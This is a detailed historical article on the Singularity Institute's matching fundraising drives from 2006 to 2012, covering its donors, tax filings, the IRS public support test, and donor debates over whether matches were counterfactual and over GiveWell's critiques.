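# Singularity Institute fundraising and matching challenges, 2006 to 2012

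## The institute before its first drive, and how matching works

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity concerned with machines more intelligent than people. It focused at first on building a safe one, and later mainly on the danger that someone would build an unsafe one. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. From 2006 to 2012, it raised much of its money in matching drives, which it often called challenges. In each drive, one or more large donors promised to give a dollar for every dollar that other people gave over a few weeks or months, up to a fixed limit.

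Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, backed the first large drive, which opened in December 2005 with a limit of $100,000. The limit was about three times the balance SIAI had reported at the end of 2004.

### From Atlanta to Silicon Valley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met on an email list for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities through technology. They founded SIAI with Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) on 27 July 2000, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A November 2005 copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, reposted on a blog as *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives the date as 22 July, leaves out Sabine Atkins and places the founding in Atlanta.

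On its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, SIAI stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are safe for people, and a self-improving AI, or "seed AI", was a program able to understand and redesign itself. Yudkowsky (2001) gave SIAI's long-term aim as bringing about the Singularity directly, by designing and teaching such a program. By the Singularity, SIAI meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky also announced that SIAI had obtained tax-exempt status as a public charity, which allowed donors in the United States to deduct their gifts from taxable income. SIAI began to accept donations in April 2001.

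SIAI's stated purpose changed over the years, as Timelines records from the returns. In 2007 it became to develop safe, self-modifying AI and support a community of researchers. In 2010 SIAI added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. By 2013, under the new name, the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, with building one mentioned last and only "as necessary". Tyler Emerson (2004) had already expressed this caution in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's bulletin, telling supporters that SIAI would start no project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity as a whole. The same bulletin said SIAI was looking for programmers to build the AI, so people who gave in 2005 were still funding a plan to build AI.

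The institute had very little money. The fullest account of its early tax returns is *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011), which covers the filings from 2002 on. Brandon Reinhart was a reader of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky later started, and had no ties to the institute and had not previously donated to it. SIAI ended 2004 with $32,445.76, a figure that is off by about five dollars because of an addition error. According to its 2005 return, it should have started 2006 with $165,284, but its 2006 return reported a starting balance of $95,105. Reinhart attributes the gap of about $70,000 to programme expenses that SIAI had not fully deducted in 2005, and concludes that no money was missing. The lower figure is probably correct, and it is still roughly triple the balance a year earlier.

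Yudkowsky lived on research grants from the institute. Reinhart found that SIAI paid these from 2002 to 2005 and reported salaries for its key officers only from 2006. The returns carry a note that no public funds went into the grants, since Yudkowsky was also an officer. But in the spring of 2004, SIAI asked its supporters for money specifically to keep Yudkowsky at work. This seems to contradict the note, unless "public funds" had a narrower meaning, such as government money.

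That appeal appeared in the May 2004 bulletin, which also lists all nine donors from March and April. Edwin Evans, who would help to back a much larger drive in 2010, gave $7,000, and Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200. Two people gave $200 once, and five gave between $10 and $150 a month. The total for the two months was about $9,000, more than three quarters of it from Evans. According to the reposted Wikipedia article, SIAI's funding doubled every year up to 2002, but SIAI was founded in 2000, so its funding can have doubled only twice, from a very low base.

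Emerson had joined as executive director in March 2004, the institute's second full-time employee according to the Wikipedia copy. Yudkowsky had written to supporters about the need for a director almost a year earlier. Emerson listed fundraising, nonprofit management and marketing among the new director's main concerns. Emerson had previously helped organise a conference on accelerating technological change at Stanford University. In February 2005 SIAI moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. The advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, followed in August and began working full-time. Thiel's challenge opened four months later.

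### How a matching drive works

SIAI had tried matching on a small scale before Thiel. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson asked major donors to pledge a combined $10,000 in matching funds so that the drive could raise $20,000. All of it would go to what the bulletin called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Jason Joachim, a monthly donor, had made the first pledge, of $2,000. The 90-day drive would start only once the matching pledges were complete.

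The charity first finds backers, the donors who supply the matching money, and agrees with them on a cap, the most they will pay. It then announces the cap and a closing date to everyone else. The backers owe one dollar for each dollar that other donors give, until the gifts reach the cap or the time runs out. If other donors give G dollars by the closing date and the cap is C, the charity receives G plus the smaller of G and C.

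If a match is capped at $100,000 and other donors give $60,000 before the closing date, the backers add $60,000 and the charity receives $120,000. The terms don't require the backers to give the remaining $40,000 of their pledge. They may keep it, give it to another charity or donate it to this one anyway. If the other donors had given $130,000, the backers would have paid $100,000, and the last $30,000 would have gone unmatched. SIAI's supporters came to argue about whether its backers would really have withheld the unclaimed part of a pledge.

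Either of two sums can therefore be reported as what a drive "raised". A drive that fills a $100,000 cap brings in $200,000, but an organiser may report either number. For example, according to the Wikipedia copy, SIAI's "Fellowship Challenge Grant" raised $35,000 between July and October 2004. This is almost certainly the drive that Emerson had announced in May, but the plan allowed for only $20,000. Either the backers had increased the cap or many gifts arrived after the match was used up, and it is unclear from the article whether the $35,000 includes the backers' share. In any case, the drive brought in more than SIAI had left at the end of the year.

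### What a Form 990 records

Anyone can compare a charity's announcements with its Form 990, a public return on income, spending and assets that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file every year. MIRI has posted its own for every year since 2000 on its page *Transparency and Financials*. Smaller organisations may file a shorter version, the 990-EZ. ProPublica, whose database of nonprofit filings includes an entry for *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, gives the current limits as $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets. SIAI filed the short form for 2002 to 2004 and the full one for 2005.

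The income lines are the important ones for a study of fundraising. A charity reports gifts and grants as contributions, and money earned through its activities, such as conference ticket sales, as program service revenue. Interest has its own line. For spending, the blank *Form 990* (2005) from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a section where the charity states its main purpose and describes what each programme achieved and cost.

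The return has no separate line for matching drives. It combines the drive's gifts, the backers' money and all unrelated donations into one figure for contributions, so a reader cannot tell a year with a successful drive from a year in which one rich supporter gave a large sum. Donors' names are also hard to find. Reinhart could identify some of SIAI's major donors mainly because the institute's return for 2009 happened to include details of large gifts from several earlier years.

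Some drives were also split across two tax returns, because SIAI's tax year ended on 31 December and several drives ran over New Year, when many Americans make their charitable gifts. If the earlier drive with $60,000 in gifts received $25,000 of them in December and the rest in January, and the backers paid their whole share after the close, the first year's return would include $25,000 from the drive and the second year's $95,000, both mixed with other income. Thiel's first challenge ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. Some of the rise in SIAI's balance during 2005 may therefore have come in the last twelve days of the year, but the return alone doesn't show how much.

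### The public support test

A charity that depends on a few rich donors has a legal problem as well as a practical one. American tax law separates public charities from private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company and face stricter rules and extra taxes. To remain a public charity, an organisation must pass a public support test. The IRS explains in its final regulations, *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), that the test is meant to ensure that a small number of large donors do not fund the organisation.

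The public support test has two versions, and the relevant one is for charities that depend mainly on donations. Under the thresholds in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, at least one third of the organisation's support must come from the general public. A charity below that level can still qualify with 10% if it meets a "facts and circumstances" test, which requires it to explain to the IRS why it is publicly supported despite the low figure. *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), by the law firm Public Counsel, explains that a steady effort to attract public support is part of that case.

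The calculation divides a charity's public support by its total support. Large gifts count in full toward total support, but a gift from an individual, a company or a private foundation counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support in the measuring period. In Public Counsel's example, a charity with $100,000 in total support may count the first $2,000 from any one donor as public support. The limit does not generally apply to grants from governments or other publicly supported charities. Giving through a private foundation, as Thiel later did, gains a rich donor nothing under this rule.

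The measuring period changed while SIAI was running its drives. Under the older rule, the IRS looked at the four years before the year being tested, so the test for 2006 would have covered 2002 to 2005. The redesigned Form 990, used from the 2008 tax year, came with a five-year period ending with the year being tested. Under the newer regulations, a charity that passes keeps its public charity status for that year and the next, and one that fails two years in a row becomes a private foundation. A charity may leave out an unusual grant if its size was unexpected and counting it would endanger the charity's status, but gifts from a donor who gives every winter would be unlikely to qualify.

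Suppose three donors each gave a charity $500,000 over the measuring period, and small donors, none of whom reached the limit, gave another $1 million. The limit is 2% of the $2.5 million total, or $50,000, so the three large donors together count for $150,000. Public support is $1.15 million, or 46% of the total, and the charity passes comfortably even though three people supplied 60% of its money. If the small donors had given only $500,000, the total would be $2 million and the limit $40,000. Public support would then be $620,000, or 31%, and the charity would have to make its case under the facts-and-circumstances test.

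SIAI used the rule in its appeals, and at one point told supporters that it was running short of public support. On this argument, small gifts were worth more than their face value because they allowed the institute to accept more from its largest donors.

Matching suits a charity in that position well. If the three large donors in the first example give another $200,000 outright, total support rises to $2.7 million, the limit rises to $54,000, and the public share falls from 46% to 43%. If they instead offer $100,000 as a match and small donors fill it, total support is the same, but the public share rises slightly, to just under 47%. This advantage depends on small donors giving the other half. If one more wealthy donor gives it instead, the drive still raises $200,000 but barely helps the charity meet the test.

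## The drives from Peter Thiel to Jaan Tallinn, 2005 to January 2011

SIAI ran at least four large matching drives between December 2005 and January 2011. Three of them reached their matching caps of $100,000, $100,000 and $125,000. The 2007 drive had by far the highest target, $400,000, and almost certainly missed it. Thiel backed the first two drives, and his foundation made a separate matching offer to a hall of wealthy guests in December 2010.

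### Thiel's first challenge

Thiel made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and by 2005 he ran Clarium Capital, a San Francisco hedge fund. By the time his challenge closed on 19 February 2006, other donors had given the full $100,000. Timelines calls the drive the "$100,000 Singularity Challenge", while Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) calls it a $200,000 drive because it counts both the donations and Thiel's match. According to Wikipedia, SIAI planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford University. Neither account gives the number of donors, so it is unclear whether the drive broadened the institute's support or drew on a few more rich people.

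Thiel also joined SIAI's advisory board on 13 February, six days before the drive closed. The conference, the first Singularity Summit, took place on 13 May with free admission. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) sent to a mailing list, names Thiel and Emerson as moderators and Clarium as a co-sponsor.

The blog Fight Aging!, which covers longevity research, had praised Emerson for turning SIAI into a professional organisation and winning Thiel as a patron. Emerson wrote in that spring to correct this. According to the reply, included in the blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, Thiel had become involved partly because SIAI's vision and objectives impressed him, and especially because of Yudkowsky's work. Emerson had an interest in promoting the institute, but the explanation is easier to believe because it gave the credit to others.

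A reader of the same post asked what the money was for. SIAI's website still gave the institute's purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and the reader wondered why people who feared a disaster wanted to hurry it along. Someone replying for SIAI said that parts of the site were four or five years out of date. The institute, they said, aimed to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if the research gave good grounds, and it needed money to hire very gifted researchers.

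Thiel's $100,000 commitment to SIAI was small compared with the $3 million in matching money he put up later in 2006 for the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that funds research on reversing ageing. According to Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 25 2006* (2006), Thiel would add $1 for every $2 that others gave before the end of 2009, half the rate of the SIAI match.

### The $400,000 challenge of 2007

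Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported the second drive on 10 May 2007. SIAI wanted the money for long-term research on safe, stable, self-improving AI, and released a ten-minute video of interviews to promote the drive. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a broader appeal, in which SIAI said it planned to expand its research, education and outreach that year. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had recently joined SIAI's board of directors.

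Thiel pledged $200,000, and a further $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days, according to a statement, evidently his, that Fight Aging! quotes. If the period began on 10 May, donors had until 24 June.

The $400,000 was most likely the cap on matching funds, with Thiel supplying half and other backers the rest, since SIAI thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. But the first drive had been described with two different figures, and a "$400,000 challenge" could also mean $200,000 from Thiel and $200,000 from everyone else.

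The result is even less clear. SIAI announced on its blog when the 2010 and 2011 drives reached their targets, but no such notice is known for the 2007 drive. The lack of a notice is only weak evidence of failure, because the blog was new. Its oldest surviving post dates from 10 July 2007, two months after the drive opened.

In 2011 a donor who went by the name Rain thought that the drive had not got halfway to its goal by the deadline, and guessed that this had reduced Thiel's later giving. Michael Vassar remembered a figure of about $270,000. Both were relying on memory after four years, and Vassar did not become SIAI's president until 2009, after the drive.

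Rain and Vassar may have been describing the same result. If donors gave $270,000 and the backers matched it, the drive reached 68% of a $400,000 cap and brought in $540,000. But if Vassar's figure included the match, donors gave $135,000, or 34% of the cap, and Rain was also right. Vassar cited the figure to correct Rain, so he presumably believed the drive had passed halfway, but he may have been comparing a total that included the match with the cap.

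Reinhart's *SIAI* lists three large gifts for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel therefore paid $75,000 less than the basic pledge. This is the best evidence that the drive fell short, although some of the money could have arrived in 2008.

Thiel's $125,000 fits Vassar's figure of $270,000 whether that figure counts only donors' gifts or includes the matching money. If Thiel and the other backers split the match equally, they paid $250,000 to match $250,000 in gifts, so the gifts alone were close to $270,000. If Thiel's money was used first and the others never had to pay, donors gave $125,000 and the drive raised $250,000 in total, which is also close to $270,000.

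Zahra and Cartmell together gave $198,000, but the records do not show whether they gave as backers or as ordinary donors, which could decide the matter. If they gave in response to the match, their gifts alone took the drive almost to the halfway mark, and Rain was very probably wrong. If they were the other backers, their gifts come close to the $200,000 that Thiel had not pledged, but it would be strange for them to have paid nearly everything they owed when Thiel did not. The drive probably raised between $250,000 and $540,000 including the match, and the surviving evidence does not support a narrower estimate.

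Rain's guess about Thiel is easier to check. In February 2011 SIAI's staff described their finances to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2011) noted that about $250,000 of the past year's income had come from Thiel, twice the amount listed for 2007. If the drive disappointed Thiel, any effect on his giving did not last.

There is no sign of a drive in 2008. Timelines lists none for 2008 or 2009, but it also omits the drives of 2007 and early 2010, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no drive took place. SIAI may not have needed one in 2008, since Reinhart found that it was apparently still spending a surplus from 2007. Emerson left early in 2009, Vassar took over that February, and in November an intern uncovered a theft from the institute.

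### The Research Challenge of 2010

The next known drive was the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, with a $100,000 cap and a 28 February deadline. Donors were already trying to give in January, and the drive may have opened in the last weeks of 2009. SIAI thanked the backers without naming them.

This time SIAI published a list of proposals, most of them for academic papers, and donors could give to a specific proposal or to the general fund. One paper would deal with "hard takeoff", the possibility that an AI could improve itself so fast that nobody had time to react. Another would estimate how many lives a dollar spent on the risks of AI might save. There were also grants for visiting researchers.

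Most donors left the choice to SIAI. Of the $100,000 they gave, $78,455 went to the general fund and $21,545 to particular projects, and only two papers received specific funding. Money for a proposal that attracted too little support apparently went back to the general fund. One person gave €35 towards a paper on collective action problems, which failed to attract enough support, and expected the money to end up in the general fund.

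The papers themselves came slowly. By 2011 their progress was as follows:

- The paper on whether human goals are coherent had appeared at a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work.
- A paper on software minds and economic growth had reached a conference but no journal. It had received no earmarked money.
- A conference had accepted the paper on containing a superintelligence, but the organisers then cancelled the event.
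- The collective action paper had become a submission to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Springer published in 2013.
- An outside author had never delivered the paper on lives saved per dollar, and a second author had not finished it.

One of SIAI's researchers blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take. SIAI had expected to find skilled authors easily, partly through its Visiting Fellows programme, which brought students and researchers to the institute for two or three months. It had also planned to report to donors on the projects, but the researcher admitted that this had gone badly. Earmarking seems to have had little influence on what SIAI produced. Work on the collective action and economic growth papers continued without earmarking, and the money mostly paid for the institute's general running costs.

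The drive only just reached its target. A few days before the deadline, SIAI was still $11,840 short. After it publicised the gap, more than 45 people gave a total of over $4,500, about $100 each, and larger gifts, including one of $2,000 and one of $1,450, helped cover the rest. One donor, Rain, was giving SIAI 22.5% of that year's gross income, most of it during the drive. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!*, posted the day after the deadline, confirms that donors reached the target on the last day. The many small gifts also helped SIAI with the public support test.

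### Breakthrough Philanthropy

In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy acquaintances to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco to hear from eight organisations he favoured, including SIAI. Among the others were the SENS Foundation, an ageing-research offshoot of the Methuselah Foundation, and the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing settlements at sea. Each group had about five minutes to speak. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that also took part, said Thiel hoped to move donors towards causes with higher risk and higher possible reward.

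Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports that the Thiel Foundation would match guests' gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. The reporter estimated that 200 people had come, so the foundation would have paid at most $1.6 million. SIAI could have received at most $200,000 of that, plus the same amount from the guests, but the actual total is unknown.

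One rich donor could fill much of the cap in SIAI's own drives, but this offer's limit on each guest meant that SIAI needed many people to donate. Thiel admitted to the audience that the groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, and argued that this was natural for anything nobody had done before.

SIAI was also not the largest recipient of Thiel's money. In January 2011, Hogan (2011), a director of the Seasteading Institute, announced that the Thiel Foundation would give that institute up to $1 million that year. Half of the money would match the first $500,000 from other supporters. SIAI's total spending was then about $500,000 a year.

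### Tallinn and Evans

SIAI opened its next drive on 21 December 2010, while the Thiel Foundation's offer was still running. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) states that Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans would match every gift until 20 January 2011, up to $125,000. Under the published terms of both offers, a guest of Thiel's who gave $1,000 in the last days of December seems to have qualified for both matches.

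Tallinn was an Estonian programmer who had helped found the internet calling service Skype and the investment company Ambient Sound Investments. He had only recently begun to support SIAI. Evans, the main donor of spring 2004, was now the chief executive of Quinly, a mobile app start-up.

In a statement for the drive, Tallinn wrote that machines would take over from humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth during this century, and that "we have only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found no organisation in his part of the world that took the problem as seriously, so he decided to support one ten time zones away. SIAI's staff gave Karnofsky another account, in which Tallinn spent several days in the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and found no one. They were answering Karnofsky's complaint that few impressive people endorsed the institute,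 so they had a reason to make the search sound thorough. Later that year, Tallinn defended the underlying argument, telling GiveWell (2011) that the disruption humans had caused over the past 100,000 years showed how explosive intelligence could be.

The appeal was more general than the one of early 2010 and offered no list of papers to choose from. MIRI addressed it to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity for each dollar given. MIRI cited the Visiting Fellows, a finished first draft of a book on rationality, more than a dozen talks, a Summit with an audience of over 600, and a resident faculty that had grown from three researchers to as many as four.

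Some supporters used the drive to set up their own matches. One, who had never given a significant sum, promised $500 if somebody else gave $1,000. Another person did, and the first then paid. Unlike many large backers, this donor had made it clear that the money depended on someone else's gift.

The drive reached its cap. In MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!*, SIAI reported $125,000 in gifts and a total of $250,000 for its work in 2011. That was enough for about six months at the spending rate its staff described to Karnofsky in February. The staff also said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

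Donors also gained a larger part in running the institute. In a 2011 comment on Reinhart's *SIAI*, someone familiar with the institute's affairs wrote that the board had changed greatly and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. The commenter did not name the donors, though Evans and others fit the description.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lists totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation, $1,631,447 for Tallinn and $639,196 for Evans. The totals are not exactly comparable, because MIRI's figures for recent donors, including Tallinn and Evans, also count matching money that their gifts attracted. The Thiel entry covers only the foundation, so it may leave out personal gifts. Timelines dates Thiel's important role in MIRI's funding from the first drive to 2015.

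Of the other two large donors of 2007, Cartmell appears on MIRI's donor list with $146,700, about half of it from that year. Zahra does not appear, perhaps by choice, since MIRI lists only people who wish to be recognised. Evans gave for much longer than either. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI thanks him among the donors of about $5,000 or more, 21 years after his first recorded gift.

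## The drives of 2011 and 2012, and the arguments over giving

SIAI ran four more drives between July 2011 and January 2013, and donors met the target in all of them. Including matching funds, the drives raised about $923,000. The first winter drive seems to have had no match, which makes it a useful comparison for the others.

| Drive | Opened | Deadline | Target for gifts | Backers | Total raised |
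|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2011 | July 2011 | 31 August | $125,000 | 19 | $250,000 |
| Winter 2011–12 | 27 December 2011 | 20 January, later 20 February | $100,000 | none named | $143,049 |
| Summer 2012 | July 2012 | 31 July | $150,000 | 4 | $300,000 |
| Winter 2012–13 | 6 December 2012 | 5 January, later 20 January | $115,000 | 8 | $230,000 |

### Nineteen backers in place of two

Tallinn and Evans had put up the whole of the previous $125,000 match. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists nineteen backers for the summer 2011 match of the same size, counting one couple as a single backer. Evans was among them again, as were Zahra and Cartmell, the large donors of 2007. The list also included Luke Nosek, another co-founder of PayPal, and "Clippy", a LessWrong user who wrote in the character of an AI obsessed with paperclips.

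MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) reports that the drive reached its cap near midnight on 29 August, two days early. In the comments on LessWrong's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011), a donor recalled that the total had been below $30,000 about two weeks earlier. If the donor remembered correctly, about three quarters of the money arrived in the last two weeks.

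Yudkowsky was publishing a novel online chapter by chapter, "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", about a Harry trained in science, and it had thousands of devoted readers. He promised them the next chapter on 30 August, or sooner if the drive reached $50,000. One donor had planned to wait until the last day to see whether the match would fill, but gave $1,000 at once because of this promise. The offer may have started the late surge, though it gave readers no reason to contribute the remaining $75,000.

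Some readers disliked the fundraising methods. One was uncomfortable that the donation form had $1,000 already filled in. Another complained of an "artificial sense of urgency" but then donated.

A more serious complaint was about the institute's claim that its Rationality Minicamp, a one-week course in clearer thinking, had been "wildly successful". A reader repeatedly asked for evidence. The organisers replied that they had surveyed the participants and a control group on income, happiness and social ties, and would survey both again after a year. But the control group consisted of applicants whom SIAI had turned down at the final stage, so any later difference might only show that SIAI had picked promising people. One organiser said that by "success" they had meant something more like a successful party or conference. Because of the camp, SIAI had also decided to try to hire one of the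 organisers, Luke Muehlhauser, full-time, and several donors said this was partly why they were giving.

### Would the backers have given anyway?

In July 2011 a LessWrong commenter called bentarm questioned whether the match was counterfactual, meaning that SIAI would lose the backers' money if other donors did not give. SIAI was in effect claiming that some twenty regular supporters had spare money that they would give only if others gave the same amount. Bentarm asked what they would do with it otherwise, and whether they had signed an agreement to spend it on a giant party. If they would give it to SIAI anyway when the drive ended, another donor's $100 brought the institute only $100, and the promise to "double your impact" was false.

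One reply quoted SIAI's own explanation of the public support test, under which small gifts allow a charity to accept more from its largest donors. The test could explain why backers' money might depend on other people's gifts, but it explains a drive with two rich backers much better than one with nineteen. If SIAI received $2 million over the measuring period, each donor could give $40,000 before any of it stopped counting as public support, and the average pledge was $6,600. Most of the backers were therefore probably helping SIAI pass the test with their own gifts, whether or not anyone matched them. The quoted text used the old four-year measuring period, so its warning that SIAI was short of public support may have been out of date.

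One backer answered the question by describing what would happen to their own pledge of $1,100, which their employer, Microsoft, would match. SIAI would get the full amount if the drive reached its target, but if it reached only 80%, SIAI would get 80% of the $1,100, and the backer would spend the rest on a party and post pictures. That meets the objection, since some of the money would have gone elsewhere if the drive fell short. With Microsoft's contribution, each dollar given against this pledge would have brought in three. But the pledge was less than 1% of the cap, and the backer described the plan as "totally non-binding".

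Other replies argued that a deadline prompts people to give. There is some evidence for this. One donor gave $2,000 on top of a usual yearly gift and welcomed the broad base of backers, and another added $512 to a monthly donation. But bentarm had asked about the backers' behaviour, and a drive can have a deadline without a match.

SIAI's record helps little, because most of its matches filled and their backers never had to choose whether to pay the full pledge anyway. The likely exception is 2007, when Thiel appears to have paid $75,000 less than the basic pledge. If he paid less because the drive fell short, his match was at least partly counterfactual. Nothing similar is known about the 2011 backers, apart from the one with the party, and donors had little reason to believe that their gifts were worth double.

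### Eight lives per dollar

Even a genuine match could only double the value of a gift, and how much good SIAI did with a dollar was far more uncertain. SIAI researcher Anna Salamon had estimated eight lives saved per dollar at the 2009 Summit, and readers argued over her estimate during the 2011 drive.

One commenter, who had not watched the talk, worked backwards from the figure of eight lives per dollar. About 7 billion people were alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction would save about seven lives on average. To save eight, each dollar would have to cut the risk by slightly more than one in a billion. SIAI spent roughly $500,000 a year, so at one in a billion per dollar, doubling its budget for a year would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction.

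This calculation leaves out the match and assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. It also counts only people already alive, and including future generations would make the result far larger. The commenter thought 1 in 2,000 was not obviously crazy, but more than they would grant an organisation merely for saying it reduced the risk of extinction.

Another reader, who had skimmed the video, objected that Salamon's inputs seemed high and that the talk did nothing to justify them. Such an estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, and each one makes it less likely to be right. If ten independent assumptions are each 80% likely, for example, all ten will hold only about 11% of the time. People also reason badly about very large numbers. The objectors therefore thought the claim improbable before hearing the case for it, and wanted strong evidence.

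The reply was that estimates are the best anyone has, that a danger may come without rigorous warning, and that someone who refuses every uncertain action with huge stakes is guaranteed not to help. This is a reasonable argument against ignoring the risk, but it does not support the figure of eight or giving to SIAI over any other group working on the problem. SIAI still lacked the paper on lives saved per dollar that it had proposed in 2010.

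The estimate would favour giving even if it were a thousand times too high. A dollar would then save 0.008 lives, or one life for $125, which is cheaper than the usual estimates for health charities. The important question was whether donors should trust such calculations at all.

### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky had already raised that question in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), accepting that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but not considering SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, Karnofsky compared the case for giving to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, given confidence in the numbers, but had no such confidence in SIAI's case and could not comfortably put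 its chance of success above any threshold, however low. Someone who was sure that the chance exceeded 0.01% could reasonably disagree.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, responded with an analogy to voting. A voter in a swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower that risk by one in a billion. Beckstead could not prove that a lifetime of effective donations would achieve this reduction, but he found it plausible, whereas Salamon's estimate required the same reduction from a single dollar.

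When Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011, they agreed that nobody should support the institute because of a Pascal's Mugging. Karnofsky wanted to know whether to call SIAI a "hold" for existing donors, meaning they should keep giving, or a "sell", meaning they should stop. To judge the team, Karnofsky asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider. They were trying to publish more, but feared that products based on general AI research might help somebody build an unsafe machine.

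Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn that May, about two months before the summer drive opened. According to GiveWell's edited transcript, Tallinn vouched for the team's intelligence and its grasp of the problem, but knew little about its research output. He wanted SIAI to use extra money to expand its search for safety tools, but also said it seemed to "have enough funding for what they're doing now". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call, and suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to whatever actually happened. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster above 10%, and thought doing nothing was much worse than working on tools that might prove useless.

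### A winter without a match

MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 towards a new website, research papers and the next Summit. It named no backers and promised no match. Louie Helm, SIAI's development director and one of the backers of the summer drive, brought the appeal to LessWrong in a post titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011).

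One reader advised donors to read GiveWell's interview first, and thought it was a bad sign that SIAI had reported no immediate plans for new money. Helm objected that Karnofsky had chosen to interview Jasen Murray, who ran a student programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that both Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had corrected the notes before publication. Helm admitted not knowing this. Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, made the better argument that the interview was old and that SIAI had since published a strategic plan.

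The appeal gave donors little information about what an extra dollar would do. Its plans for the coming year began with the Summit, which, as one reader noted, roughly paid for itself. In January 2012, Karnofsky commented on GiveWell's old post that SIAI's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

Helm also claimed that GiveWell's method would have led it to reject smallpox eradication, and credited the point to Carl Shulman, an SIAI researcher. Shulman corrected this too. Karnofsky had argued that a donor should start from how effective charities usually are and adjust any very high estimate heavily towards that level. Shulman agreed with the principle, but thought that the distributions in Karnofsky's examples gave outstanding successes almost no probability, although several have occurred. Karnofsky answered that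 extraordinary claims needed extraordinary evidence, which SIAI could still supply.

The money for the winter drive took eight weeks to arrive. In mid-January, Muehlhauser's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) reported just over $40,000. The report was the first in a monthly series, which he started because SIAI had done a poor job of telling supporters about its progress. By early February the drive was still about $30,000 short, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), and SIAI had moved the deadline back a month. One supporter promised a T-shirt to anyone who gave $100, but at least one donor never received theirs. MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) gives the final total as $143,048.84 from 101 donors, an average of about $1,400. Roughly half came in during the last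 few weeks.

These donors gave $18,000 more without a match than others had given to fill the summer match. The comparison is rough, because the winter drive benefited from the end of the American tax year and a long extension, and some of the summer's backers may have been among the 101. It still suggests that SIAI's supporters did not need a match to give. It is harder to tell whether the backers needed one, but the institute received $107,000 less than in the summer.

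### Karnofsky's critique and SIAI's reply

Karnofsky published GiveWell's fullest assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell still did not recommend the institute. Karnofsky thought the institute's case for the importance of its work was wrong and badly argued, doubted that it had the right people, and warned that its work might make an AI catastrophe more likely. That warning is a serious problem for the eight-lives estimate, which assumes that a donation can only reduce the risk. If a donation can also increase the risk, a small chance of success is no longer enough to justify giving, however many lives are at stake.

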